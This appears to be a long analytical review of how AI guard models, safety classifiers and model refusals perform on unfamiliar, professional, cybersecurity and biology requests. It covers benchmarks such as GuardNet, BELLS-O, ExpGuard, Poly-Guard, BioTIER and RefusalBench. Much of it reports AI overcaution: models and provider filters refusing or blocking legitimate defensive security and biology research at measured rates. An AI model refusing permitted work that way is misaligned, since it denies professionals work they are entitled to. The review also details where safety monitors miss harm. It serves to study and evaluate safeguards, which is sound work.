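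In *GuardNet* (2026), the prompt-injection detector protectai-v2 got an F1 of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlapped with public data, and 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, a set of plain requests it had not seen. The paper treats this as evidence of memorisation, but the detector may have scored zero because plain requests are outside what it was built to detect. In Fomin's tests, ProtectAI's detector flagged 0% of plain harmful requests, 73.6% of jailbreaks and 100% of the password-extraction attempts.

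Shifts in policy can't explain the whole gap. The Enron emails are harmless under any sensible rule, yet the probes flagged many more of them when the emails were new to them. The gap also remains without the single-label datasets, averaging 12.5 points on five datasets that mix malicious and harmless samples.

These results justify asking the vendor which sources it kept entirely out of training and how the classifier did on each. They don't give a buyer a standard correction, such as subtracting 8 points from any published score, because the difficulty of the same attack dataset can vary widely between models. Fomin's Llama probe caught 98.9% of one set of injections, while the smaller Qwen probe caught none of them.

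### The same problem in hate-speech detection

Researchers who build hate-speech detectors encountered this problem years earlier. By 2019, Arango, Pérez and Poblete had warned that published scores might not hold for data outside the datasets used to produce them, and Wiegand and colleagues had described how those datasets were biased.

In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) later compared academic test sets with a realistic sample. They drew 240,000 posts at random from all posts on Twitter on September 21, 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three people labelled each post. They scored detectors by average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. The detectors averaged 87.2% on short examples written to test known difficulties, 40% on academic datasets, and 9.4% on the random posts.

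Much of that fall could come from prevalence alone, since only 0.7% of the random posts were hateful and precision drops when violations are rare. Random guessing would have an average precision of about 0.7%, so 9.4% is poor but far better than chance.

The kind of text also mattered. Posts that were offensive but not hateful made up 32.3% of the 50 highest-scoring posts in an average sample. Political hate was common on Twitter but often rare in the academic datasets. Detectors did better where the academic datasets covered the same targets of hate as the real posts (a correlation of 0.76), but the amount of labelled data was not significantly related to performance. The prevalence of hate speech may also explain some of the variation in performance, because India had both the most hate speech and the highest score. For someone buying a classifier for a specialised field, this suggests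 that 100,000 more general examples may help less than a smaller set covering the field's borderline cases.

### Guard models on newly written prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten current guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones, many of which put a request in a business or research setting. All ten were less accurate on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate on the public prompts, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points, but it got only 56.2% of the public prompts right.

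These drops in accuracy are partly due to the different mix of prompts. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, and a permissive guard model gets nearly all harmless prompts right. Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell by 26.2 points, but its recall, calculated from Young's totals, was low on both sets, at about 22% on the public prompts and between 19% and 27% on the new ones. Qwen3Guard's recall fell from about 90% to between 29% and 36%, so the change in mix doesn't fully explain its decline.

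That decline doesn't prove that Qwen3Guard had memorised the public prompts, as Young acknowledges. Young wrote the new prompts to be harder, and some of their labels are debatable. At least one prompt that the paper presents as an attack looks like an ordinary question about defending a company. Annotators agreed closely on the labels (a kappa of 0.89), but Qwen3Guard's own policy may not cover those prompts.

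Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) provide a better-controlled comparison in *BELLS-O*. They tested 24 systems on 1,100 harmful prompts. They wrote 300 of the prompts by hand, took 420 from public datasets and generated the rest with a language model. Two of them approved every prompt under one policy, keeping only those that were clearly harmful.

| System | Recall, public prompts | Recall, handwritten prompts |
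|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 97.9% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.5% | 81.8% |
| WildGuard | 96.7% | 85.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 80.6% | 52.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.2% | 41.9% |

All 24 systems caught a smaller share of the handwritten prompts than of the public ones, with a median difference of about 11 percentage points. The drop isn't confined to models trained as guards, since it also appeared in GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are general models prompted to give a verdict. The handwritten prompts may be harder, or the general models may have seen the public ones in training as well.

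If new prompts alone caused Qwen3Guard's roughly one-third recall in Young's test, its 91.0% here would be hard to explain. Waibl and colleagues counted its middle verdict, "Controversial", as a detection, which probably raised the score. But the main reason for the gap is likely that their prompts had obvious intent, while many of Young's looked like normal work. Professionals' dual-use requests also look like normal work, so Young's test, though flawed, may be closer to the difficult requests that specialists send.

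Newly generated prompts can also contain cues that inflate a classifier's score. In the first run of BELLS-O, a small Mistral model detected about 97% of harmful prompts, a suspect result because another Mistral model had written some of them. After the researchers paraphrased the generated prompts, its detection rate fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. They concluded that the small model had been detecting traces of the other Mistral model's writing style. A vendor that uses one model to write both its training and test prompts could get a similarly inflated score.

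Several systems still caught 93% to 95% of all the harmful prompts while flagging fewer than 1% of the harmless ones, and specialised guard models matched the leading general models. That revises the result of *BELLS-O*'s predecessor, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), in which general models consistently beat five commercial products. But the harmless prompts were short and obviously harmless, with no long documents or code, so the low false positive rates are weak evidence of how these systems would treat a chemist's or a lawyer's requests. Tests with professional vocabulary, such as ExpGuard, are more relevant to those users.

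### Confidence on unfamiliar text

A classifier that made more errors on new data would be easier to manage if it also became less confident, because a provider could send the doubtful cases to a stronger model, as in the cascades described earlier. This works only if the confidence scores are well calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, checked this for nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. They sorted predictions into bins by confidence and computed the expected calibration error:

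$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|a_m - c_m\right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of predictions, $n_m$ is the number in bin $m$, $a_m$ is the share of those that are correct and $c_m$ is their average confidence. If a model makes all its predictions with 95% confidence and gets 80% right, its calibration error is 15 percentage points.

Several of the models gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence, whether or not that confidence was warranted. Calibration error also varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another. On a set of jailbreak prompts, it reached an F1 of 92.8% with a calibration error of 34.9%, so good classification didn't guarantee usable confidence scores. In a cascade, where only low-confidence verdicts go to a stronger model, confident errors are not rechecked. These are 2024 models, and newer ones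 may be better calibrated.

Training can improve calibration, but the improvement may not extend to every kind of text. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) trained six guard models to give the same score to different wordings of the same answer, which cut calibration error by up to 40%. They then rewrote answers in styles absent from training, including legal language and pirate talk, and counted how often at least one rewrite changed the verdict. After training, the share of Llama Guard 3 8B's confident "unsafe" verdicts that changed fell from 58% to 37%, but the share of its confident "safe" verdicts that changed rose from 6.5% to 10.0%. For the 8B version of Granite Guardian, the share of confident "safe" verdicts that changed rose from 18.9% to 26.9%.

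## Tests with professional vocabulary: finance, medicine, law and cybersecurity

Professional vocabulary could make a classifier miss harm or block ordinary work. Researchers have mostly looked for missed harm in finance, medicine and law, and for blocked work in cybersecurity.

### How the ExpGuard test works

Choi and colleagues built a test of 2,275 items to go with their guard model, ExpGuard. It has 964 items on finance, 771 on medicine and 540 on law. Some are single prompts and others pair a prompt with an answer. The team made them in four steps:

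1. A program collected terms from Wikipedia's pages on the three fields and removed the names of people, places and organisations.
2. GPT-4o picked out the terms that someone could use in a harmful request, and three people voted on those. This left 2,646 terms: 989 in finance, 1,012 in medicine and 645 in law.
3. GPT-4o wrote harmful prompts around the terms, with Wikipedia summaries as background, and harmless prompts based on Wikipedia articles. Other language models wrote the answers.
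4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max each assigned every item to one of 13 harm categories or to "unharmful". The team kept an item only if at least two of the three chose the same category and their verdict matched what the generator had set out to write.

Several of the paper's authors, who have worked in banking, then checked the finance labels. They agreed very closely with the three models, with a kappa of 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for answers. But they were correcting existing labels, and people tend to agree more with labels when they can see them than when they label from scratch. No doctor or lawyer checked the medical or legal labels. Choi and colleagues argue that the finance result supports those labels too, which is plausible but untested.

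The fourth step probably made the test easier. The team discarded a harmful prompt if it used a term so obscure that two of the three large models called the prompt harmless. A guard model would most need expert knowledge to classify those prompts.

The test also covers only part of what makes a professional's request detailed. The short prompts are one sentence long and the "long" ones are two, with no files or data attached. The vocabulary comes from Wikipedia, and the team told GPT-4o to leave out terms specific to one country. That is a serious limitation for law, because most legal work is done under a single country's rules.

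### Specialist scores against public ones

Choi and colleagues ran the same guard models on their own test and on eight public ones. Comparing the results can show whether professional terms lower the scores. The figures below are F1 scores, given as percentages. The public columns average six tests for prompts and five for answers.

| Guard model | Prompts, specialist | Prompts, public | Answers, specialist | Answers, public |
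|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 84.4 | 84.2 | 77.4 | 78.8 |
| Aegis Guard (defensive version) | 82.9 | 75.5 | 87.2 | 65.3 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 75.5 | 75.5 | 75.3 | 67.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.1 | 78.9 | 84.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama Guard (original) | 59.3 | 69.7 | 46.5 | 57.7 |
| ShieldGemma | 17.3 | 68.4 | 9.3 | 58.0 |
| ExpGuard | 93.3 | 85.7 | 92.7 | 78.5 |

Several guard models trained on ordinary conversation do no worse on the specialist test. WildGuard's F1 scores hardly differ, and Llama Guard 3 loses 7.8 points on prompts but gains 17.4 on answers. The comparison is rough because F1 depends on prevalence, which differs between tests, but it gives little support to the idea that unfamiliar terms are a general weakness of guard models.

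Answers may be easier to classify than prompts because they state plainly what a technical prompt only implies. Another possible reason is that the dataset's answers include refusals, which a classifier can recognise as harmless without knowing any finance or medicine.

The paper also reports only F1 scores, so a buyer can't determine whether a model tends to miss harmful prompts or block harmless ones. If half the test prompts are harmful, WildGuard's score of 84.4 could describe two classifiers that a bank would regard as very different products: one that misses 27% of the harmful prompts and blocks no harmless ones, or one that misses 5% of the harmful prompts and blocks 30% of the harmless ones.

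ShieldGemma's score is less ambiguous because it is so low. On the same assumption, the model caught only about a tenth of the harmful prompts. It scored 2.4 in finance, 11.8 in law and 38.5 in medicine, as one would expect from a model whose rules cover physical harm better than fraud.

Some older moderation services did even worse. Detoxify, Google's Perspective API and OpenAI's Moderation API all scored between 0.3 and 0.5 on the specialist prompts, and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety scored 14.1. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence that such services are severely limited on specialised content. But the four services also scored below 10 on HarmBench, whose requests mostly don't depend on professional terms. They scored between 68 and 81 on OpenAI's public content-moderation dataset.

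The services probably scored near zero because they don't cover the categories tested. Their developers designed them to find material such as hate, threats and sexual content, and a polite request for help with fraud contains none of these. This is a gap in the policy, so teaching the services financial terms such as "haircut" wouldn't close it. A bank still can't rely on such a service to stop fraud.

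### What ExpGuard's own score shows

ExpGuard beat WildGuard by 8.9 points on specialist prompts and 15.3 on answers. But the 19,907 specialist items in its training data came from the same pipeline as the test, so ExpGuard, unlike its rivals, had been trained on specialist prompts written in GPT-4o's style. A similar problem arose with ordinary cross-validation in Fomin's study, where training and test samples shared sources and the scores overstated performance on new data.

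Choi and colleagues gave GPT-4o sample prompts to imitate. The harmful samples are questions about how to carry out a scheme, while the harmless ones are about how regulators detect it or how to do something similar lawfully. A classifier could learn to tell them apart by this difference alone, without understanding the technical term in either. Real professionals, however, often ask how to carry something out, and they seldom add that they mean to do it legally.

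To see what the specialist data contributed, the team retrained ExpGuard without it. F1 on specialist prompts fell from 93.3 to 85.3, close to WildGuard's 84.4, so nearly all of ExpGuard's lead over WildGuard on these prompts came from the specialist data. The average on public prompts barely changed (85.7 to 85.1). On specialist answers, F1 fell only from 92.7 to 92.0. ExpGuard's lead was larger on answers than on prompts, but it must have come mostly from something else, such as the general training data.

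This experiment can't separate the effect of finance knowledge from the effect of familiarity with the pipeline, because removing the data removes both. A test written by different people would help distinguish them, which matters to anyone considering training on domain data as a remedy.

Some of the labels are also debatable. One prompt labelled harmful asks about arbitrage betting, which means backing every outcome with different bookmakers to guarantee a profit. The paper notes that this "isn't always illegal", although many betting platforms forbid it. Another prompt asks how to question potential jurors to exclude those with diverse viewpoints. Questioning jurors is standard procedure, but the paper treats this aim as harmful. One of the 13 harm categories is "Unqualified Professional Advice", which a company might reasonably block in a consumer chatbot and allow in a tool for doctors.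 A guard model that follows a narrower policy than the paper's will be marked as missing harmful prompts on such items, even if it interprets the vocabulary correctly.

### Eight domains in Poly-Guard

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built the examples in *POLY-GUARD* from rules instead of terms. They collected more than 150 policy documents, from bodies such as bar associations and financial regulators, and used GPT-4o to extract over 1,000 rules. They then used language models with weak safeguards to write examples that broke each rule, and had each example rewritten into a harmless counterpart on the same topic. The dataset doesn't cover medicine, but has more than 100,000 examples in eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation.

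The team tested 19 guard models. Each cell below gives F1 followed by recall, both as percentages.

| Guard model | Finance | Law | Cybersecurity | Code generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 90.4 / 86.0 | 80.2 / 74.3 | 85.0 / 90.0 | 63.8 / 54.6 |
| WildGuard | 86.5 / 77.1 | 76.4 / 63.8 | 80.2 / 86.2 | 55.0 / 50.3 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 64.6 / 82.8 | 62.2 / 86.6 | 88.0 / 86.2 | 51.0 / 36.0 |
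| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 49.6 / 49.0 | 44.2 / 49.2 | 81.6 / 69.8 | 13.8 / 7.5 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 1.9 / 1.0 | 2.8 / 1.5 | 51.3 / 51.9 | 25.3 / 22.7 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.6 / 0.3 | 3.3 / 1.8 | 0.3 / 0.1 |

The two tests agree in several places, although they were built differently. WildGuard does well in finance on both, ShieldGemma catches almost nothing there, and the older services again score close to zero.

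Poly-Guard gives a second reason to doubt that jargon is the main problem. Cybersecurity has at least as much technical vocabulary as law, yet all 19 models had a higher F1 in cybersecurity than in law. The original Llama Guard scored 61.9 in cybersecurity and 11.8 in law. Llama Guard 3 did well on cybersecurity but very badly on code generation, where the rules cover things like insecure programming patterns. The most likely explanation is that most developers of guard models had cyberattacks in mind when they wrote their policies, and fewer thought about forged court filings or careless code.

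Changes between versions fit this explanation. On Instagram's rules, the Llama Guard series' F1 score for misinformation rose from 0.045 in the first version to 0.692 in the fourth. Its score for hate speech peaked at 0.777 in the third version, then fell to 0.734 in the fourth.

Missing context also seems to matter. Kang and colleagues compared single statements or instructions with conversations in which the user's aim emerges gradually. With the weakest models excluded, 13 of 14 scored higher on the conversations in cybersecurity and 12 of 14 in code generation, by more than five F1 points on average.

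The table's recall and F1 scores also show whether a model errs more by missing harm or by raising false alarms. F1 lies between precision and recall, so when recall is above F1, precision is below it, and the model raised more false alarms than it missed harmful items. In finance and law, WildGuard and Granite Guardian have recall below F1, so they mostly err by missing harm. In cybersecurity their recall is above F1, so they mostly err by raising false alarms, as do MD-Judge 2 and a guard built on GPT-4o. These inferences are approximate because the published figures appear to average over risk categories. Kang and colleagues conclude that guard models generally tend to miss harm rather than raise false alarms, but their own cybersecurity results appear to be an exception for some of the better models.

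Llama Guard 2 is an exception in law, where it was one of the worst products despite its high recall. It caught 86.6% of the harmful examples, but its F1 was only 62.2 because it also flagged many safe ones. The safe and harmful examples are roughly balanced, so a system that blocked everything would have had an F1 of about 67.

F1 can also make a model look better than it is. The 1B version of Llama Guard 3 had an F1 between 0.46 and 0.52 in every domain, with recall close to its F1, while flagging prompts by tossing a coin would give about 0.50. Its average F1 was still higher than the 8B version's (0.485 against 0.423), and Kang and colleagues infer from this that larger models aren't always better.

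### Requests from student cyber defenders

Attackers and defenders in cybersecurity need much of the same information. For example, someone writing malware and someone removing it after a break-in both need to know how malware can survive a restart. This makes cybersecurity a good source of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US event in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, all from 2024. The study examined the models' own replies, so its findings concern refusals by the models, not blocks by their providers.

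The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The models most often refused requests about system hardening (43.8%), which means configuring a computer to resist attack, and malware analysis (34.3%). They refused none of the requests about analysing logs.

Campbell and colleagues then searched the requests for 11 alarming terms, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". The models refused 30.5% of the requests that contained at least one of these terms and 11.2% of the rest. This comparison is observational, although Campbell and colleagues call the two groups "semantically equivalent". The students wrote different requests about different problems, and those who used the word "payload" may also have been asking for riskier things.

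The team also trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. Classifiers using text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content, predicted refusals with an AUC of 0.827. Those using two keyword features, one for alarming terms and one for claims of authorisation such as "blue team" (the defending side), reached only 0.572. Campbell and colleagues conclude that models respond to how similar a request's meaning is to harmful content rather than to particular words.

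That complicates the simple keyword story, but the two results are easier to reconcile than they look. If $q$ is the share of requests with an alarming term, the published rates imply

$$0.305\,q + 0.112\,(1-q) = 0.122$$

which makes $q$ about 5%. Roughly 120 requests contained a term, and they account for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals. For a single yes-or-no feature,

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + a - b}{2}$$

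where $a$ is the share of refused requests that have the feature and $b$ is the share of answered requests that have it. Here $a$ is about 0.13 and $b$ about 0.04, which gives an AUC of about 0.54. The keyword list would therefore predict refusals poorly even if the words had a large effect wherever they appeared. Alarming terms may well raise the risk of refusal, but most refusals in this study must have some other cause.

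The embeddings don't identify that cause, because they represent wording and style along with meaning. Wang and colleagues' probes, described earlier, reacted largely to sentence structure. An embedding might also reflect that a request really is for something closer to an attack.

Requests that claimed authorisation were refused more often than those that didn't (21.8% against 11.6%). When the team had a language model remove the claims, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. This is the study's only before-and-after comparison, and it didn't test the effect of alarming terms. The team doesn't report resending the original requests, so part of the fall could be chance variation in the replies. The highest refusal rate in the paper, 50%, was for requests with both a claim and an alarming term, but by the same arithmetic as above, there were only about ten of these.

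### How the study counted refusals

Campbell and colleagues identified refusals by matching patterns in the replies. When three of them read 200 replies, they judged 35% to be refusals, while pattern matching had flagged 50%. They therefore describe their refusal rates as upper bounds.

But the patterns missed some refusals as well. The two methods agreed on 80% of the replies, which means that about 65 of the 100 flagged replies were real refusals and so were about 5 of the 100 unflagged ones. In the full dataset, unflagged replies are far more common than flagged ones. If the same proportions hold there, the true refusal rate is

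$$0.65 \times 12.2\% + 0.05 \times 87.8\% \approx 12.3\%$$

The two kinds of mistake would almost cancel out. The sample has so few missed refusals that the true figure could easily be some percentage points higher or lower, but 12.2% isn't clearly an overestimate.

The comparisons between groups are less reliable. One of the patterns matches phrases like "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about malware could contain. False matches may therefore be most common in replies to requests with alarming terms, which could explain some of the difference between 30.5% and 11.2%. A buyer who repeats this kind of test should have people read at least the flagged replies and a sample of the others in each group.

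The study also counts every refusal as an error because every request came from a sanctioned competition, but a provider might consider some of those refusals correct. One refused request, meant for training competitors, was for a tool that tries default passwords on every web application on a network. Anthropic has since placed such credential attacks in a category that it means to block for ordinary users of Fable 5, since it's impossible to tell from the text alone who has permission. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes rating requests on five properties, which would at least make such decisions explicit. The properties are the request's contribution to an attack, the risk from that attack, its technical complexity, its benefit to defenders, and how often legitimate users would make the request.

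### False positives in current cyber safeguards

The models in the competition study are two generations or more behind those that defenders use now, and the strongest current models have separate cyber classifiers. In July 2026, Anthropic published the categories that Fable 5's classifier should distinguish:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware development or debugging | Block |
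| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, malware reverse engineering | Allow |

Anthropic says that any blocks in the benign category are likely to be false positives caused by the safety margin. Vocabulary is a poor guide to which category a request belongs in. The table lists debugging malware as prohibited and reverse engineering it as benign, but requests for the two could share nearly all their technical terms.

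Security professionals complained about the classifier as soon as Fable 5 came out in June. Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, told SC Media that the model rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, found that asking it to "write secure code" was enough to trigger the classifier. A practitioner said in SecurityBrief that routine terms such as CVEs, the catalogue entries for publicly known vulnerabilities, frequently sent requests to the weaker model. According to SC Media, users had also filed more than 30 complaints in April, before Fable 5's release, about blocks on apparently harmless content in Claude Code, including cybersecurity teaching material.

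These reports fit the idea that the classifiers react to alarming words. They can't show how often this happens, because people post about the requests a system blocks and not about the hundreds it answers.

Anthropic's one early figure, given at launch, is that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This counts correct blocks as well as mistaken ones, so the practitioner in SecurityBrief was wrong to call it a 5% false positive rate. It also covers sessions on every subject, and the safeguards respond to biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model as well as to cybersecurity (The Hacker News, 2026). The rate for security teams could therefore be far higher.

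In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic said it expected the new model's cyber classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. (Its August announcement about biology gives the same percentage for a separate result.) But the two models have different rules. Opus 5 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, and Anthropic considered it much less capable than Fable 5 of turning vulnerabilities into attacks. Some of the expected reduction therefore comes from a decision to allow more, not from a better classifier.

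Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 (September 2026) has the best-designed measurement. Anthropic sampled real cyber-related traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Anthropic then checked how many of those sessions each model's classifiers would block. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's but more than Opus 5's. Anthropic says it kept a wider safety margin on Fable 5.1 because that model is better at cyberattacks than Opus 5.

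Real traffic includes the code, files and long sessions that ExpGuard's one-sentence prompts lack, so this design comes much closer to a professional's experience. But the sample leaves out anyone who had already taken their security work elsewhere because of earlier blocks. Axios quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between models as saying that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of such blocks. Restricting the sample to purely defensive sessions also removes the ambiguous ones, where most disagreements would arise. Finally, the labels come from a language model applying Anthropic's policy, so the test measures whether the classifier follows that policy, not whether the policy suits defenders.

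Axios also reports that some users could see about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session after the September update. Like both 85% figures, this is a relative change, not a false positive rate.

Evidence about OpenAI is thinner. Vaughan (2026), in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, a post on a personal blog, describes complaints between May and July from users of OpenAI's coding tool Codex, including security professionals and game designers. On July 9, an update started treating ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft, and OpenAI withdrew it within four days. If the account is right, the trigger was an action rather than an alarming word, so a test made only of prompts would have missed the fault.

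Over-blocking can also come from the model itself. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5 on cyber-related coding requests in June, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but it also refused more harmless ones. Adjusting a classifier's threshold would not have prevented these refusals, because they came from the model.

By October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed secure code review, sorting security alerts and finding vulnerabilities in one's own source code among the tasks open to every user of its general models. Anthropic warned that the classifiers might interrupt malware analysis, though it had classed malware reverse engineering as benign three months earlier. Professionals whose work the classifiers block can apply for verified access with looser settings, but Anthropic tells them to expect some refusals and blocks on permitted work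 even with that access.

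## Tests with biological research tasks

Three groups published biology benchmarks in 2026 that measure both misses and wrongful refusals. Their results look contradictory. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered roughly 98% or more of the benign questions in BioTIER but refused 57.9% of the benign prompts in RefusalBench and about 44% of the ordinary research tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal.

### Direct questions in three risk tiers

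Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote BioTIER's 542 prompts by hand for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Marshall and colleagues sorted them into three sets. The first has 249 prompts on a narrow range of high-risk topics, which they think models should refuse to answer for any general user. Another 149 concern dual-use research, which models should answer for vetted scientists but not for the public. The remaining 144 are harmless, though 60 of them cover subjects close to the risk boundary, such as epidemiology and laboratory safety.

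Each prompt was a single message with no files or tools, and the team sent it ten times to each of 52 models. The team recorded a refusal if the provider's filter stopped the answer, or if a jury of three language models found that the reply lacked the substance the user had asked for. Vague replies were counted as refusals, but useful answers surrounded by warnings were not.

On the two sets of prompts that models should refuse to answer for the public, the rate of correct refusals ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the benign prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 only 78.7%.

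Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate of 96.4%, equivalent to about 384 of the 398 prompts, is good for a public chatbot but not for a research institute. At most 249 of the refused prompts were high-risk, so the model refused at least 135 of the 149 dual-use prompts, or 90%. Under BioTIER's recommendations, a vetted scientist should have received answers to all the dual-use prompts. The test used ordinary access, and a provider might treat a verified account differently.

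SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* calls over-refusal "a minority failure mode" and says that overcautious models mostly made judgement errors at the edge of risk. The published counts partly support this. Sonnet 4.6 refused 23 of the 60 near-boundary prompts (38%) in at least seven of ten runs, compared with 10 of the other 84 (12%). For Opus 4.7 the figures were 35% and 8%. Errors were more common near the boundary, but both models also wrongly refused about one in ten questions well away from it, on subjects like structural biology and parasitology.

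BioTIER's benign prompts are generally shorter and more conceptual than its hazardous ones, partly because the team wanted high-level questions about risky subjects. A few describe a failed experiment in detail, but most don't resemble the requests a working scientist would send with a protocol attached. So BioTIER mainly compares detailed hazardous requests with simple harmless ones, and a model could score well partly by refusing whatever looks practical.

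### Scores that changed within weeks

Marshall and colleagues tested four models in May 2026 and again on July 2, with the same prompts and grading.

| Model | Hazardous prompts refused, May | Hazardous prompts refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |

Each score averages 398 prompts over ten runs, so random variation can't plausibly explain shifts of 12 to 28 points. Gemini's shift evidently came from a filter that Google had added or switched on, because the provider's filter produced none of Gemini's refusals in May and almost all of them in July.

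The shifts also make the ranking of the 52 models less reliable, because the team ran most of them only once, on dates from early April to late June. GPT-5 scored 73.4% in April and GPT-5.5 scored 67.2% in May. GPT-5.5's score then fell by more than twice that six-point gap over the next seven weeks, so the gap is weak evidence of which model is stricter today.

All four models' scores on benign prompts stayed within about two points. Marshall and colleagues conclude from Gemini's result that a provider can increase safety without reducing usefulness. That is true of the questions they asked, but nearly every model already scored close to 100% on them, and the score might hardly change if a filter began to block detailed laboratory work. RefusalBench would be a better check, but its published Gemini results date from May.

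### Protein-design prompts that differ in their target

Weidener and colleagues built RefusalBench to measure how much the biological target affects refusal. It has 141 protein-design prompts in 47 groups of three. The prompts in a group ask for nearly the same work, such as designing a protein that binds tightly to a target. The benign version names a human protein, and the borderline and dual-use versions name targets from the two riskier tiers described earlier. The prompts include no data files, but they are concrete. The published examples name the software to use and ask for protocol steps.

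The team sent each prompt five times to 19 models in May 2026. A "strict refusal" is a reply that declines outright or deflects to a different task. The paper's methods section defines it differently, but the published totals fit this definition. Overall strict refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6.

The table shows seven of the models. The first version of Youden's J subtracts the benign refusal rate from the dual-use refusal rate. The second replaces the dual-use prompts with 15 separate prompts that ask openly for something harmful.

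| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Overall | J, dual-use | J, openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
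| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% | 20.7% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.13 | 0.92 |

Kimi refused most often and hardly distinguished between the tiers. Grok ranked first on both versions of J but seventh for overall refusal. Weidener and colleagues conclude that refusal rates are a misleading measure of safety, and the table supports their conclusion.

However, J depends on which refusals count as correct, and the dual-use label can be disputed, as in the cobra-toxin example. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered most of the dual-use prompts and refused 96% of the openly harmful ones, so it scores poorly on the first version of J and very well on the second. The paper ranks models by the first version, while the live leaderboard from Applied Scientific Intelligence, the company that made the benchmark, uses the second. GPT-5.4 Mini is fifth in the paper and 19th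 on the leaderboard.

A high J doesn't prove that a model understands the biology. In the paper's dual-use example, the prompt describes the target as a toxin and a regulated agent. A crude filter could refuse that prompt and allow the other two just by detecting those words.

Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many benign prompts as Opus 4.6, while both refused every dual-use prompt. Weidener and colleagues call this a regression. The change certainly made the model less useful to protein designers, but the test couldn't have shown a benefit, because Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt and the test includes no jailbreaks. Opus 4.7 was also unusually strict on BioTIER. Results for Sonnet 4.6 differed between the two benchmarks. It was the worst model on BioTIER's benign questions but refused slightly fewer of RefusalBench's benign prompts than Opus 4.6 did.

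### Research tasks with data files

The tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal come closest to a scientist's daily work. Fourteen experts wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks that are hazardous. Most include data such as sequences, protein structures or protocols. The text of the hazardous requests doesn't reveal the danger, which takes technical analysis to find.

Wintermute and colleagues gave the tasks to ten models running as agents, which can open files and use software. Some models ran in two harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools), for a total of 16 configurations. Each configuration attempted every task three times.

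The configurations refused between 7% and 74% of routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of hazardous ones. Nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones, so their J would be negative. In most configurations, provider blocks outnumbered model refusals. For GPT-5.5, the provider blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model declined another 4%.

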